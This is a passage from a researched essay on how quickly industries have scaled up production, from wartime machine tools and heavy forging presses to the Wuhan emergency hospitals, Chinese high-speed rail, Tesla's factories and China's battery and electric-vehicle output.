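By the end of 1942 the aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed. Common types were plentiful by the middle of 1943, but some specialised plants still lacked tools. Late tool deliveries helped delay Bell's B-29 bomber plant in Georgia that year. Chrysler's aircraft-engine plant in Chicago needed more than 7,000 tools and had about three quarters of them in late 1943.

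The delay caused by the shortage is hard to estimate. Time reported that late in 1940 William Knudsen, the car executive who oversaw defence production, expected new engine and parts plants to reach quantity production in 12 to 18 months. New engine plants took an average of 23 months to reach full output. The gap suggests a delay of five to eleven months, though quantity production and full output are not quite the same, and plants had other troubles too.

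The figure is similar for the Korean War. In the summer of 1950 the armed services asked the engine maker Pratt & Whitney to double its production in 9 months and triple it in 15. Doubling took 15 months, and in early 1952 the company expected tripling to take 24. Its factory manager blamed several problems, including machine tools. A delay of six to nine months matters a great deal in a war, but is short compared with the several years each buildup lasted.

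Factories could also use their existing tools more intensively. Ristuccia and Tooze find that American growth in these years was "capital-saving", meaning that output rose faster than the stock of machines. German growth depended more on adding machines, and American investigators estimated after the war that Germany had finished it with more machines per worker. But extra shifts do not help a plant that lacks an essential type of tool. In 1952 the car maker Buick needed 1,984 tools, in theory one of every type the job required, to set up a pilot line for a new jet engine. It had 507, and toolmakers were promising some of the others for 1954.

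### Fear of the slump

Toolmakers could have expanded sooner, but many did not want to. Time described their attitude in 1940 as a "wholesome fear of overexpansion". Machine tools last for decades, so customers who have just equipped a factory may not return for years. Early in 1942 Time calculated that the industry was about to do ten normal years' work in one, and might then have little to do until 1954.

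The government tried to remove this risk with "pool orders", which it began placing in February 1941. It promised to buy tools before any manufacturer had asked for them, and paid 30 per cent in advance. When a manufacturer ordered the same tool, its order replaced the government's. TASC's *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985) reports that pool orders made up 3 per cent of new orders at first and nearly half in 1942. The War Production Board placed the last orders of the main programme in July 1943. Warner & Swasey's output peaked at about the same time, at 750 machines a month, up from 80 in 1939.

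The timing of pool orders suggests that they contributed less to the industry's growth than wartime officials claimed. Few were placed until the second half of 1941, and by then output was already several times its 1939 level. They probably contributed more to the final doubling in 1942. TASC tried to check the officials' claim but could not, because there was no way to tell what toolmakers would have done without the orders.

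The slump that toolmakers had feared came after the war. The government sold 300,000 surplus tools at about 15 cents on the dollar, and the industry's output fell for five years. By July 1950 it was shipping $25 million worth of tools a month, down from an average of $128 million in 1942. Japan's toolmakers fared even worse. Their number fell from about 445 in 1943 to about 33 in 1952, and their annual output fell from 60,134 machines to about 5,000.

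The industry was therefore weakened when the Korean War began, and the American government was slow to help it. For the first year toolmakers lacked adequate prices and priority for materials, and monthly shipments rose from $25 million to about $48 million. In August 1951 the government raised its price ceilings and gave toolmakers first claim on machine tools for their own plants, and it later improved their access to metals. Shipments had taken a year to nearly double, but they nearly doubled again in the next six months, to about $86 million in January 1952. Some of the later gain must have come from workers hired in the first year who had since learned the job, but the government had clearly wasted time. The backlog fell from 23 months of output in July 1951 to about 13 in May 1952.

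Meanwhile, some of the surplus tools stood idle in schools, which had bought them cheaply and could not legally resell them. A Florida manufacturer found a lathe, never uncrated, in a shed behind the local high school. Officials recovered more than 450 tools from schools and colleges in the first months of a programme to reclaim them.

One cancelled contract shows why toolmakers distrusted forecasts. In September 1951 the government ordered 757 large lathes of a type made by Bullard, which was to have them built by Fisher, a car-body maker. Days earlier a senior Air Force official had written that the Air Force could take as many of these lathes as anyone could produce. By November Bullard could find no contractor who wanted them, and in February 1952 the government cancelled the order, a few weeks before the first delivery was due. Critics alleged that Bullard had undermined the deal to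 avoid creating a competitor. Bullard denied it, and the Air Force confirmed that it no longer needed the lathes. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business blamed poor administration in the Air Force.

### How a heavy press works

A forging press squeezes hot metal into shape. In closed-die forging, workers place a heated block between two hard steel dies with the shape of the part cut into them. Fluid under high pressure drives pistons that force the dies together, and the metal flows to fill the space. The force equals the fluid pressure times the total area of the pistons. To exert 50,000 tons, or 100 million pounds, with fluid at 4,500 pounds per square inch, a press needs about 22,000 square inches of piston. Eight pistons, each about five feet across, would provide that area, and the frame must withstand the same force pulling it apart.

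A press's force limits the size of the parts it can make. If an aluminium alloy needs 20 tons per square inch to fill the die, a 15,000-ton press can forge a part with an area of 750 square inches, about the size of a small table top. A 50,000-ton press can forge one of 2,500 square inches, or about 17 square feet.

Without such a press, manufacturers had to join smaller pieces or cut the part from a solid block. In 1951 the Air Force wanted a machine that could cut a 200-pound wing part from 2,800 pounds of metal, which would turn 93 per cent of the metal into scrap. Large presses could therefore reduce the need for machine tools as well as save metal.

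Very large presses are rare because they are expensive and only a few industries need parts so big. A handful of presses can supply all of those industries, so a single aircraft company has little reason to buy its own. Building a press also takes very large castings and forgings, and other big machines to finish them.

### The Heavy Press Program

American engineers learned how useful such presses were by examining captured German aircraft, which had wing spars made in one piece. The United States then took more than a decade to build presses as large as it wanted.

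| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1942 | The Army's air arm urges a heavy-press programme |
| 1945 | A mission to Germany finds a 30,000-ton press, which goes to the Soviet Union; the United States takes two of 15,000 tons |
| 1946 | An American press of 18,000 tons is complete |
| 1948 | Aircraft companies decline to support larger presses |
| By 1949 | The government decides to build them |
| By early 1952 | Officials authorise 17 presses, at a cost of about $400 million |
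| 5 May 1955 | The first 50,000-ton press starts work, at Alcoa in Cleveland |
| October 1955 | The second starts work, at Wyman-Gordon in Massachusetts |

Boing Boing's *The machines that made the Jet Age* (2012) gives the 1949 decision and the date of the first press. ASME's *#89 Wyman-Gordon 50,000-ton Hydraulic Forging Press* gives the date of the second, and the Senate report covers the earlier steps.

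The first 50,000-ton press began working about six years after the decision, but construction took less time. The Senate report describes the programme as recently authorised in the first half of 1952, so the two giant presses took somewhat more than three years from authorisation. Officials had promised the whole programme by late 1954 or early 1955, so the two presses were less than a year late.

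Deciding whether to build the presses took most of the thirteen years after 1942. In 1948 the aircraft companies believed that their needs did not justify the expense. That was reasonable for any one company, but the industry soon found work for the presses once they existed. Alcoa's press was busy from the start and made wing spars for the B-58 bomber and landing-gear parts for the B-52.

More money in 1952 might not have produced presses much sooner. A retired general wanted to add a 75,000-ton press, and Samuel Anderson, the official responsible for aluminium, was inclined to agree that the country would need it. But Anderson warned that the existing programme was already using so much machining and construction capacity that enlarging it would probably not speed it up.

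### Reactor vessels, transformers and turbines

A similar queue formed for nuclear reactors in the late 2000s. A reactor vessel is the thick steel container around the core, and makers prefer to forge it in large rings because this leaves fewer welds to inspect. Japan Steel Works dominated the market for the largest pieces. It forged them from ingots of up to 600 tonnes and could supply only a handful of reactors a year. Reactor companies paid deposits years in advance to keep their places. The firm and its competitors in China and South Korea expanded, but the Fukushima accident of March 2011 then removed much of the demand they had expected.

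Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, are the more recent case. Manufacturers design most of them to order, wind the copper coils partly by hand and dry the insulation in ovens for days. The average American lead time was about a year in 2021. By mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put it at 128 weeks, and at 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. Manufacturing had not become much slower, so most of the added time was spent waiting in a queue.

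New factories will not shorten that queue immediately. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million plant for large transformers in Virginia, which it expected to open in 2028.

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, which are used to generate electricity. At the end of 2025 GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 83 gigawatts of turbines. It planned to raise its output to 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026 and 24 by 2028. Even at 24 gigawatts a year, filling these bookings would take about three and a half years, so a new customer, such as a data-centre developer, could expect to wait until around the end of the decade.

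GE Vernova's planned increase from 20 to 24 gigawatts is small compared with a queue of that length, and the industry's history helps explain why manufacturers are cautious. American utilities and power developers ordered turbines heavily around 2000, then largely stopped. Demand fell again in the 2010s, and in December 2017 General Electric, which then owned the business, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division. Manufacturers now charge customers to reserve a place in the queue. These payments protect the manufacturers against cancelled orders, much as the 30 per cent advance protected toolmakers in 1941.

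Money alone would not eliminate the wait for turbines. The blades in the hottest part of a turbine operate in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, and cooler air flowing through fine channels inside them keeps them from melting. Only a few foundries can cast such blades, and they must decide whether demand will last long enough to pay for new furnaces.

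## What can China build in days, and what still takes it years?

Buyers had to queue for presses and turbines because few factories could make them. Chinese builders, by contrast, set their best-known speed records with parts that factories could already make in large numbers, such as steel-framed rooms and concrete railway spans. In early 2020 they opened a 1,000-bed hospital in Wuhan eleven days after getting the job. But the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed railway took more than three years to build, after about seventeen years of planning.

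### Two hospitals in Wuhan

On 23 January 2020, the day its Covid-19 lockdown began, Wuhan decided to build the Huoshenshan hospital, and two days later it decided to build the Leishenshan hospital, according to Xinmin Weekly (2020). Most of the Huoshenshan dates below come from *Strategic management and risk control of emergency hospital construction* (Zhu, Wang and Li, 2023) and *Emergency Management of Medical Wastewater in Hospitals Specializing in Infectious Diseases* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). Construction+'s *Wuhan hospital built in 10 days to battle coronavirus* reports how work on the rooms progressed.

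| Date | Huoshenshan | Leishenshan |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Crews start levelling the site at 10 p.m. | |
| 26 January | | Construction starts |
| 27 January | Levelling ends and the first prefabricated rooms go up | |
| 29 January | Waterproof ground membrane complete; more than 300 rooms nearly finished | |
| 31 January | Nearly 90 per cent of rooms assembled; work on power and communications starts | |
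| 2 February | Handover to the army | 75 per cent complete, by the official account |
| 3 February | First patients | |
| 8 February | | First patients |
| 20 February | | Whole hospital in operation |

The builders started from the design of Xiaotangshan, a hospital that crews had put up near Beijing in about a week during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease. A design firm supplied the drawings on the first day. Engineers then kept changing them to suit whichever prefabricated rooms manufacturers could deliver immediately, as the trade magazine ENR's *Ultrafast-Track Wuhan Hospitals Accept First Patients, But More Beds Needed* describes. At Leishenshan, the designers settled the basic layout in 12 hours and most of the drawings in 60, according to Bailiss in *Leishenshan Hospital*. Wards branched off a central spine, which kept patients and staff in separate corridors. The hospital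 used about 3,000 factory-made units, most of them arranged in pairs of bedrooms with a bathroom between them.

Huoshenshan had a harder site than Leishenshan. The ground varied in height by as much as 10 metres, and crews had to move about 150,000 cubic metres of earth and relocate gas lines. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such levelling would normally take at least a month or two, but it took about four days. Earth-moving is unusually easy to speed up, because many machines can dig at once on open ground. Leishenshan stood on a car park that already had a concrete base 30 centimetres thick. The hospital still took longer to build, probably because it had more than twice the floor area.

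Workers were hard to find because construction fell during the Lunar New Year holiday. Officials moved 1,400 people from five other building sites in Wuhan, and the head of one labour company drove a bus around nearby towns to collect more. On the busiest day at Leishenshan hospital, more than 15,000 people were on the site, according to *Ultra-rapid delivery of specialty field hospitals to combat COVID-19* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2020). ENR reports that the main firms were state-owned, so they could bypass the usual permits and hardly needed to negotiate contracts with hundreds of suppliers.

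Technicians installed equipment faster partly because they didn't wait for the building to be finished. Setting up Huoshenshan's 200 ventilators would normally have taken seven days, but engineers did it in three by starting while the ground outside was still mud and working from 9 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day.

The hospitals were officially complete before the work ended. According to Construction Dive (2020), a Wall Street Journal reporter found construction continuing behind barriers at Huoshenshan after it opened, and workers there later said that three of its four zones had opened only on 7 February. On 5 February the same reporter saw workers at Leishenshan who had just finished the foundation. That is hard to reconcile with ENR's *Crews Complete Wuhan Hospital in 10 Days*, which claims that the hospital was 75 per cent complete three days earlier. Both accounts might be partly right,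 since the builders worked on five zones at once. But a doctor who arrived on 9 February, the day after the first patients, recalled in China Daily's *Medical leader calls makeshift hospitals a success* (2020) that many areas still had no medical instruments. His team and the technicians needed another day and a half to get isolation wards ready. Leishenshan therefore took about two weeks to open in part and nearly four to open fully, which is still very fast.

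Neither building was a general hospital, but both were more than triage and isolation facilities, the term that health-security specialist Eric Toner preferred for Huoshenshan in Michigan Public's *PHOTOS* (2020). Leishenshan had 1,396 beds, 59 of them for intensive care, according to *The health and economic impact of constructing temporary field hospitals*. More than half of its 2,011 patients had serious or life-threatening symptoms. Leishenshan also depended on about 3,000 doctors and nurses from more than 280 existing hospitals, and nobody could have trained them in two weeks.

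A permanent hospital takes far longer, even in the same province. In Huanggang, a city near Wuhan, builders began a new 1,000-bed campus in 2013 and finished its structures in 2016. It was due to open in May 2020, and workers were still fitting it out that January when officials turned it into a quarantine hospital.

Both Wuhan hospitals closed on 15 April 2020. Officials kept them in reserve, but Bailiss considers their light modules too flimsy for long-term use. Huoshenshan stood empty behind walls in January 2025, according to Inquirer's *Wuhan keen to shake off pandemic label five years on* (2025). Xiaotangshan treated about 700 people in 2003 and then sat abandoned for 17 years until workers renovated it for Covid-19 patients, according to Michigan Public's *Whatever Happened To ... The Instant Hospitals Built For COVID-19 Patients In Wuhan?* (2020).

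### Towers from a factory

Broad Group, a company in the southern city of Changsha, applies the same method to permanent buildings. By about 2012 it had built a 15-storey hotel in less than a week and a 30-storey one in 15 days. Its best-known building is Mini Sky City, a 57-storey tower that workers assembled in 19 working days in 2014 and 2015.

The factory work took much longer than the assembly. Broad spent four and a half months making the tower's 2,736 modules before assembly began, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Business Insider's *Amazing time-lapse video shows Chinese firm building a 57-story skyscraper*. The factory made about 20 modules a day, while crews on site installed 144 a day. As with the Liberty ship Robert E. Peary, the record covers only the joining of finished sections. At that pace, a factory could supply only one such tower every four and a half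 months, even if the cranes worked faster.

The 19 days also leave out the foundations and what followed assembly. Caulfield (2016) reported in *Asia's modular miracle* that the first occupants would arrive in early 2016, about a year after the last floor went up. A Broad manager said that a similar building would take two years by conventional methods. Mini Sky City took perhaps a year and a half from the first module to the first occupants. Some of the final year may have been spent finding tenants, so the comparison is rough, but the saving was clearly months rather than two years.

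In 2021 Broad used three cranes to put up a ten-storey block of flats in 28 hours and 45 minutes. That time again excludes making the modules, which the factory had already finished. Dezeen's *Ten-storey stainless-steel apartment block built in 28 hours* describes the modules as the size of a standard shipping container, so ordinary lorries and ships can carry them.

Broad's method could not speed up the foundation work for its largest project, Sky City. The tower was to have 202 storeys and stand 838 metres high, ten metres taller than the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, which had taken six years to build. Some reports gave a schedule of seven months and others 90 days, but they were probably describing the same plan. The Urban Developer's *China Goes Sky High For Sky City* (2015) gives a total of 210 days, with 120 for prefabrication, leaving 90. Those 90 days were to start only after months of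 foundation work, according to Dezeen's *Broad Group starts work on world's tallest tower*.

Broad held a ground-breaking ceremony for its planned tower in Changsha on 20 July 2013. Within a week the project stopped because the company had not completed the approval procedures (Cole 2013, *Construction Halted on World's Tallest Building Project in Changsha*). In August Broad announced that Chinese steel was not good enough for the tower. Two years later somebody was farming fish in the flooded foundations (Gan, *Foundations for planned 'world's tallest building' used as fish farm in China*). The tower was never built, so nobody knows whether the assembly schedule was realistic.

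Permits had also limited Mini Sky City. Broad planned 97 storeys but had to build fewer because of a nearby airport, according to Construction Management.

### High-speed rail

China opened its first line for trains running at 350 km/h, from Beijing to Tianjin, in August 2008. Its high-speed rail network is now longer than those of all other countries combined. These are rounded official figures.

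| End of year | Length of network, km | Average km added per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 700 | |
| 2010 | 5,100 | 2,200 |
| 2015 | 19,800 | 2,900 |
| 2020 | 37,900 | 3,600 |
| 2025 | 50,400 | 2,500 |

The early totals depend on which lines are counted. The railway ministry claimed more than 8,000 km at the end of 2010 by including older lines it had upgraded.

China kept up this pace by building many lines at once. If an average line took four years, opening 3,600 km a year meant having about 14,000 km under construction at any time. The 1,318 km line between Beijing and Shanghai was one of the quickest of its size to build.

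| Date | Beijing–Shanghai line |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The railway ministry draws up a first proposal |
| Late 1990s to 2006 | Officials and engineers argue over whether to use magnetic levitation or wheels |
| 2006 | The government approves a wheeled railway; work starts on its Yangtze bridge at Nanjing |
| 18 April 2008 | Construction of the line officially starts |
| 15 November 2010 | Crews finish laying track |
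| 3 December 2010 | A test train reaches 486 km/h |
| 30 June 2011 | The line opens |

The official build time was just over 38 months. It would have been longer if builders had not started the Nanjing bridge about two years before the rest of the project. Testing took the last seven months.

About 80 per cent of the line runs on viaducts, which use less farmland than embankments and sink less in soft soil because they stand on deep piles. Most of the spans are concrete boxes about 32 metres long, each weighing up to 900 tonnes. Workers cast them in yards beside the route and tension steel cables inside them once the concrete has hardened. A carrier with dozens of wheels then takes each span along the finished viaduct to a gantry, which lowers it onto the next pair of piers.

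If every span were standard, the line would need about 32,000 of them. If each gantry placed two a day, one gantry would need 44 years, but 60 working on different stretches would need nine months. The yards would have to supply 120 spans a day, and if each span spent three weeks there, they would hold about 2,500 at a time. The ministry divided the main civil works into six contracts and let the contractors work simultaneously. Because the design hardly varied, the contractors could also reuse moulds and gantries on later lines.

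### Tunnels and settling ground

Tunnel work is much harder to divide. Crews can dig from both ends, and sometimes from shafts in between, but only a few machines fit at each rock face. If each crew advances 100 metres a month, a 14.5-kilometre tunnel dug from both ends takes about six years. The Dazhushan tunnel, on an ordinary railway in the mountains of Yunnan, is about that long. Its builders planned on five and a half years, but water kept bursting through the rock, and the two sides met only in 2020, after twelve years of work. The Beijing–Shanghai line has about 16 kilometres of tunnel, split among 22 short tunnels, which helps explain why it was built quickly.

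Embankments take time to build because newly placed soil sinks under its own weight. High-speed trains in China mostly run on concrete slabs, which are hard to realign if the ground moves. Chinese standards therefore require engineers to monitor a new embankment for at least six months before crews lay the slabs. Adding workers doesn't make the soil settle sooner, but builders can speed up settling by adding extra weight, or they can build a viaduct instead.

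### Where the trains came from

China first tried to develop its own high-speed train. The China Star reached 321 km/h in a test in 2002, but it was unreliable, and the railway ministry turned to foreign makers. From 2004 it offered large orders to companies that would build with Chinese partners and hand over technology. A consortium led by Kawasaki of Japan won an order for 60 trains. It shipped three complete and six as kits, and a factory in Qingdao built the other 51.

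The first of these trains entered service in early 2007, less than three years after the order. China did not introduce the Fuxing, a train built mainly to Chinese standards, until 2017. Kawasaki complained that Chinese companies were presenting adapted Japanese technology as their own, while the Chinese makers said they had redesigned it. Either way, importing a working design let China open lines years before it could have designed its own trains and built up suppliers for them.

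### Land and money

Few other governments could avoid delays over land and money as easily as China did when building railways. The Chinese state owns urban land and can take rural land from village collectives for public works, and officials largely set the compensation. Local governments usually cleared the route and received shares in the railway company in return for the land, which gave them a reason to hurry. State banks lent most of the remaining capital. Railway investment roughly doubled between 2008 and 2010, to about 840 billion yuan, as the government spent heavily to counter the global financial crisis.

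### The Wenzhou collision

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, on a line that had been open for less than two years. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172.

Lightning had blown a fuse in signalling equipment at a nearby station. The equipment should have switched the signals to red, but it kept using the last reading from before the fault, when the track was empty, and left a signal green. The lightning had also damaged track circuits, which made the front train stop. By the time it started moving again, controllers had sent the second train in behind it.

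The government's inquiry, published that December, found serious flaws in the equipment's design. It blamed the ministry for approving the equipment without adequate checks and railway staff for responding badly to the fault. It held 54 officials responsible, including Liu Zhijun, who had driven the expansion as railway minister and had already lost that post over corruption. The collision did not involve the quickly assembled viaducts. A test that cut the equipment's power while a train was on the track might well have exposed the flaw, and would have taken very little time compared with building the line.

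In August the government suspended approvals of new lines, ordered safety checks and extended speed cuts that had begun before the crash. The fastest trains slowed from 350 to 300 km/h, and none returned to 350 until 2017. Banks also became reluctant to lend, and contractors stopped work on many sites that autumn. Railway investment fell by about 30 per cent in 2011, to 590 billion yuan. The network still grew by 2,800 km in 2012 because many lines were already close to completion. In 2014 it grew by 5,400 km, one of its largest annual increases.

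The ministry owed about 2 trillion yuan at the time of the crash. China Railway, the state company that took over its lines in 2013, now owes about 6 trillion, though this includes debt for ordinary railways. The Beijing–Shanghai line makes a profit, but many lines in the poorer west carry too few passengers to cover their interest. World Bank economists estimated in 2019 that the 2015 network earned the country a return of about 8 per cent a year. Much of that return is time saved by passengers, which does not help China Railway repay its loans.

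## How quickly did China build up electric-car and battery production?

In July 2018 the American electric-car maker Tesla agreed with Shanghai's government to build a factory on the edge of the city. Eighteen months later it was delivering cars built there to customers. The official dates in the table come from SHEITC's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai* (2020), a notice from the city's economic commission. The entries for the lease and site work come from iiab.live's *Gigafactory Shanghai*, the consultation from *Giga Shanghai*, and the first handover from Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019). Weekly rates from 2021 are yearly sales divided by 52.

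| Date | Tesla's Shanghai plant |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Agreement with the city |
| October 2018 | Tesla leases 86 hectares; a ten-day environmental consultation opens |
| December 2018 | Crews put up fences and site offices |
| 7 January 2019 | Official ground-breaking |
| October 2019 | Trial production |
| 30 December 2019 | First 15 cars go to employees |
| 7 January 2020 | First cars go to customers |
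| June 2020 | About 3,500 cars a week |
| End of 2020 | More than 5,000 Model 3 saloons a week; a second model, the Model Y, enters production |
| 2021 | About 9,300 cars a week |
| 2022 | About 13,700 |
| 2023 | About 18,200 |

Tesla's Shanghai factory started production just under ten months after ground-breaking, according to the company's *Q4 and FY2019 Update*. The often-quoted eight months is probably the construction time, which PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) gives as 168 working days from permitting to final electrical work, or about eight months of five-day weeks.

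The plant's first phase had a planned capacity of 150,000 cars a year, or about 2,900 a week. The plant passed that rate around June 2020, so reaching it took about eight months, including a closure early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Only about 30 per cent of the parts in the early cars came from China, and the rest were imported.

Tesla credited the speed in Shanghai to lessons from launching the same car in Fremont, California, in 2017. The new plant also had a simpler layout, with one final assembly line instead of Fremont's two. Officials let crews start on some parts of the site while engineers were still designing others, and inspected buildings one at a time. Chinese state-owned banks lent most of the money, including a final $1.63 billion package, according to Wolf Street's *Tesla, Hit by Sagging US Sales, Goes Full-China*. Local companies had been making cars with Volkswagen and General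 Motors for decades, so experienced contractors and parts makers were nearby.

Tesla also built its second Shanghai factory quickly. The plant, which makes large batteries for power grids, finished its first product nine months after construction began in May 2024, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*.

### Tesla's plants in Germany and the United States

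Tesla's next two car plants took nearly twice as long to build as its Shanghai plant, but about the same time to reach 5,000 cars a week.

| Plant | Ground-breaking to first customer cars | First customer cars to 5,000 in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont (existing plant, Model 3) | | 11 months |
| Shanghai (Model 3) | 12 months | at most 12 months |
| Grünheide, near Berlin (Model Y) | about 22 months | 12 months |
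| Austin, Texas (Model Y) | about 21 months | about a year |

Permits caused much of the delay at Grünheide. German law allowed Tesla to build at its own risk under provisional approvals, but the company could not sell cars until the state of Brandenburg gave final approval in March 2022. Residents and environmental groups objected to the loss of trees and the plant's use of groundwater. Tesla lengthened the delay by adding a battery factory to its application, which meant another public consultation.

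Permits cannot explain why Tesla's Austin plant took about 21 months, since the company faced far fewer objections there. Both plants were larger than the first phase in Shanghai, and Austin was also meant to use a new type of battery cell, the 4680. In May 2022 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that Austin was making very few cars because these cells were scarce and the tools for using older cells were stuck in a Chinese port. Tesla had announced the 4680 in September 2020 and hoped to reach a production rate of 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year within about twelve months. It did not make enough cells in one week for about 1,000 cars until December 2022.

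The Model 3 had been the most difficult launch. Musk expected Tesla to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017, but it made 260 in the third quarter and 2,425 in the fourth. It had tried to automate too much at once. Robots at its battery plant in Nevada could not assemble modules reliably, and engineers had to rebuild part of the line and rewrite its software. In Fremont, Tesla tore out a complicated network of conveyors. One robot kept failing to pick up the fibreglass mats that went on top of battery packs. Engineers eventually tested the mats and found the cars did not need them.

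In April 2018 Musk called the excessive automation a mistake. Tesla then put up another assembly line in a large tent, with more of the work done by hand, and made just over 5,000 Model 3s in the last week of June. That was its best week so far, and the plant could not yet sustain the rate. It made 61,394 in the last quarter of 2018, an average of about 4,700 a week, and first averaged more than 5,000 a week over a full quarter in spring 2019. The ramp took eleven months if measured to the first week above 5,000, or nearly two years if measured to the first quarter that averaged above it. The best weeks at Grünheide and Austin likewise may not show what those plants could sustain.

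### Ten years of national output

Chinese statistics count battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles, including buses and lorries, as "new energy vehicles". The 2022 vehicle figure below comes from *Operation of Auto Industry in December 2022* by the Chinese carmakers' association (CAAM), and the 2025 figure from Xinhua's *China's auto output, sales reach new highs in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Xinhua's ten-month review (2026) for vehicle output, JRJ (2026) for battery output, and ifeng (2026) for sales by BYD, China's largest maker of electric and plug-in cars.

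| Year | Vehicles made, million | Batteries made, GWh | BYD's sales, thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.34 | 16 | 62 |
| 2016 | 0.52 | 28 | about 100 |
| 2017 | 0.79 | 45 | 114 |
| 2018 | 1.27 | 71 | 248 |
| 2019 | 1.24 | 85 | 230 |
| 2020 | 1.37 | 83 | 190 |
| 2021 | 3.5 | 220 | 604 |
| 2022 | 7.06 | 546 | 1,863 |
| 2023 | 9.59 | 778 | 3,024 |
| 2024 | 12.89 | 1,097 | 4,272 |
| 2025 | 16.63 | about 1,700 | 4,602 |
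| January–October 2026 | 14.51 | 2,078 | 3,622 |

The battery figures for 2015 and 2016 include only batteries installed in vehicles, and the totals from 2023 onward also include grid-storage batteries. Both differences make long-run growth look somewhat faster than it was.

The doubling time over any period is

doubling time = length of period × ln 2 ÷ ln(final output ÷ initial output)

Vehicle output rose 5.2-fold between 2020 and 2022, for example, so it doubled every 24 × 0.693 ÷ 1.64 ≈ 10 months.

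| Period | Vehicles | Batteries | BYD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2025 | 21 months | 18 months | 19 months |
| 2020–2022 | 10 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 2022–2025 | 29 months | 22 months | 28 months |

At its fastest, China's battery output doubled about as quickly as U.S. military aircraft output, measured by weight, once had. China kept up that pace for two years, compared with four for the United States.

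Output had hardly grown between 2018 and 2020. The government cut its subsidies sharply in mid-2019, and the pandemic then kept buyers at home. Weak demand limited output in those years, so existing plants supplied some of the jump in 2021. Carmakers also replaced some conventional vehicles with electric ones. China's total motor vehicle production rose from about 24.5 million in 2015 to 34.5 million in 2025. Production of electric and plug-in vehicles rose by 16.3 million, so production of conventional ones fell by more than 6 million. The totals do not show how many petrol-car plants switched to electric vehicles and how many lost business to new plants.

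BYD certainly converted some capacity, because it stopped making petrol cars in March 2022. Its total car sales, petrol included, rose from about 427,000 in 2020 to 1.87 million in 2022. On that measure, sales doubled every eleven months instead of every seven, which is still very fast for a company that size. BYD also hired on a scale comparable to the wartime aircraft companies, growing from about 288,000 employees at the end of 2021 to 969,000 three years later.

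### Twenty-five years of preparation

BYD began in 1995 as a maker of rechargeable batteries, mainly for mobile phones. It bought a small carmaker in 2003 and sold its first plug-in hybrid in 2008. CATL, now the world's largest maker of car batteries, grew out of ATL, which was founded in 1999 and also made batteries for portable electronics. ATL's managers spun off the car-battery business as CATL in 2011. BMW became an early customer and gave CATL about 800 pages of requirements, from which CATL's engineers learned a good deal about what carmakers expected.

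By the time demand surged, both companies had engineers with long experience of mass-producing cells. A new entrant could buy similar machines but would have had to hire experienced engineers away or train its own.

Government support began in 2009, but sales stayed low for years. Officials wanted factories able to make 500,000 electric and hybrid vehicles a year by the end of 2011, but companies sold about 8,000 that year and 75,000 in 2014. By one count, the state spent about 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) on subsidies and tax breaks up to 2022. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, using a broader definition, put the total up to 2023 at $231 billion. Some of the money went to fraudulent claims, and in 2016 the government punished carmakers that had claimed subsidies improperly.

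The state also protected its battery makers. Until 2019 it effectively reserved subsidies for cars with batteries from an approved list of Chinese suppliers. This kept out the Korean firms LG and Samsung while CATL and BYD expanded.

China also had an advantage in battery materials. IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that in 2025 China made over 80 per cent of the world's battery cells, about 85 per cent of the active material for their positive electrodes and more than 90 per cent of that for the negative ones. Chinese refiners had been building this capacity since well before 2020. Chinese firms also favoured lithium iron phosphate cells, which need no nickel or cobalt. These made up 83 per cent of the battery capacity installed in vehicles in China in the first nine months of 2026, according to Zhongxin Jingwei (2026).

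The two-year surge therefore came roughly 25 years after the battery companies started and more than ten years after the subsidies began. It is good evidence of how fast a prepared industry can grow, but much weaker evidence of how fast an industry can grow from nothing.

### How a battery cell is made

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes through a liquid, the electrolyte. A thin porous film, the separator, keeps the electrodes apart. Cell makers follow roughly these steps:

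1. They mix powdered active material with a binder and a solvent, and spread the paste on long rolls of metal foil.
2. The foil passes through ovens, often tens of metres long, that evaporate the solvent.
3. Rollers press the coating to an exact thickness. Machines then cut the foil and stack or wind it with the separator.
4. Workers dry the assembled cells under vacuum, fill them with electrolyte and leave them until the liquid has soaked into the pores.
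5. They charge each cell slowly for the first time, store it for days or weeks and test it.

The electrode coating has to be very even across kilometres of foil. If operators dry it too fast, the binder moves towards the surface and the coating may crack or peel off. Water reacts with the electrolyte salt to form hydrofluoric acid, so much of the plant needs extremely dry air. A metal particle much thinner than a hair can pierce the separator and short-circuit the cell.

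The slow first charge, called formation, creates a thin protective layer on the negative electrode. If this layer is uneven, the cell wears out early. Technicians then store the cells to find any that lose voltage because of tiny internal faults, which may take days to become measurable.

These waiting times make mistakes slow to correct. Suppose a plant starts 100,000 cells a day and each takes two weeks from coating to its final test. When the first faulty cell fails, another 1.4 million are already in production, and many may have the same fault. Extra charging racks would not shorten the two-week wait to find out whether a correction worked. Testing several changes in parallel and putting better sensors on the coating line both help, but neither can reveal every fault that appears only after charging.

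Small error rates also multiply, as they do in chipmaking. If ten successive steps each produce 98 per cent good cells, the overall yield is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

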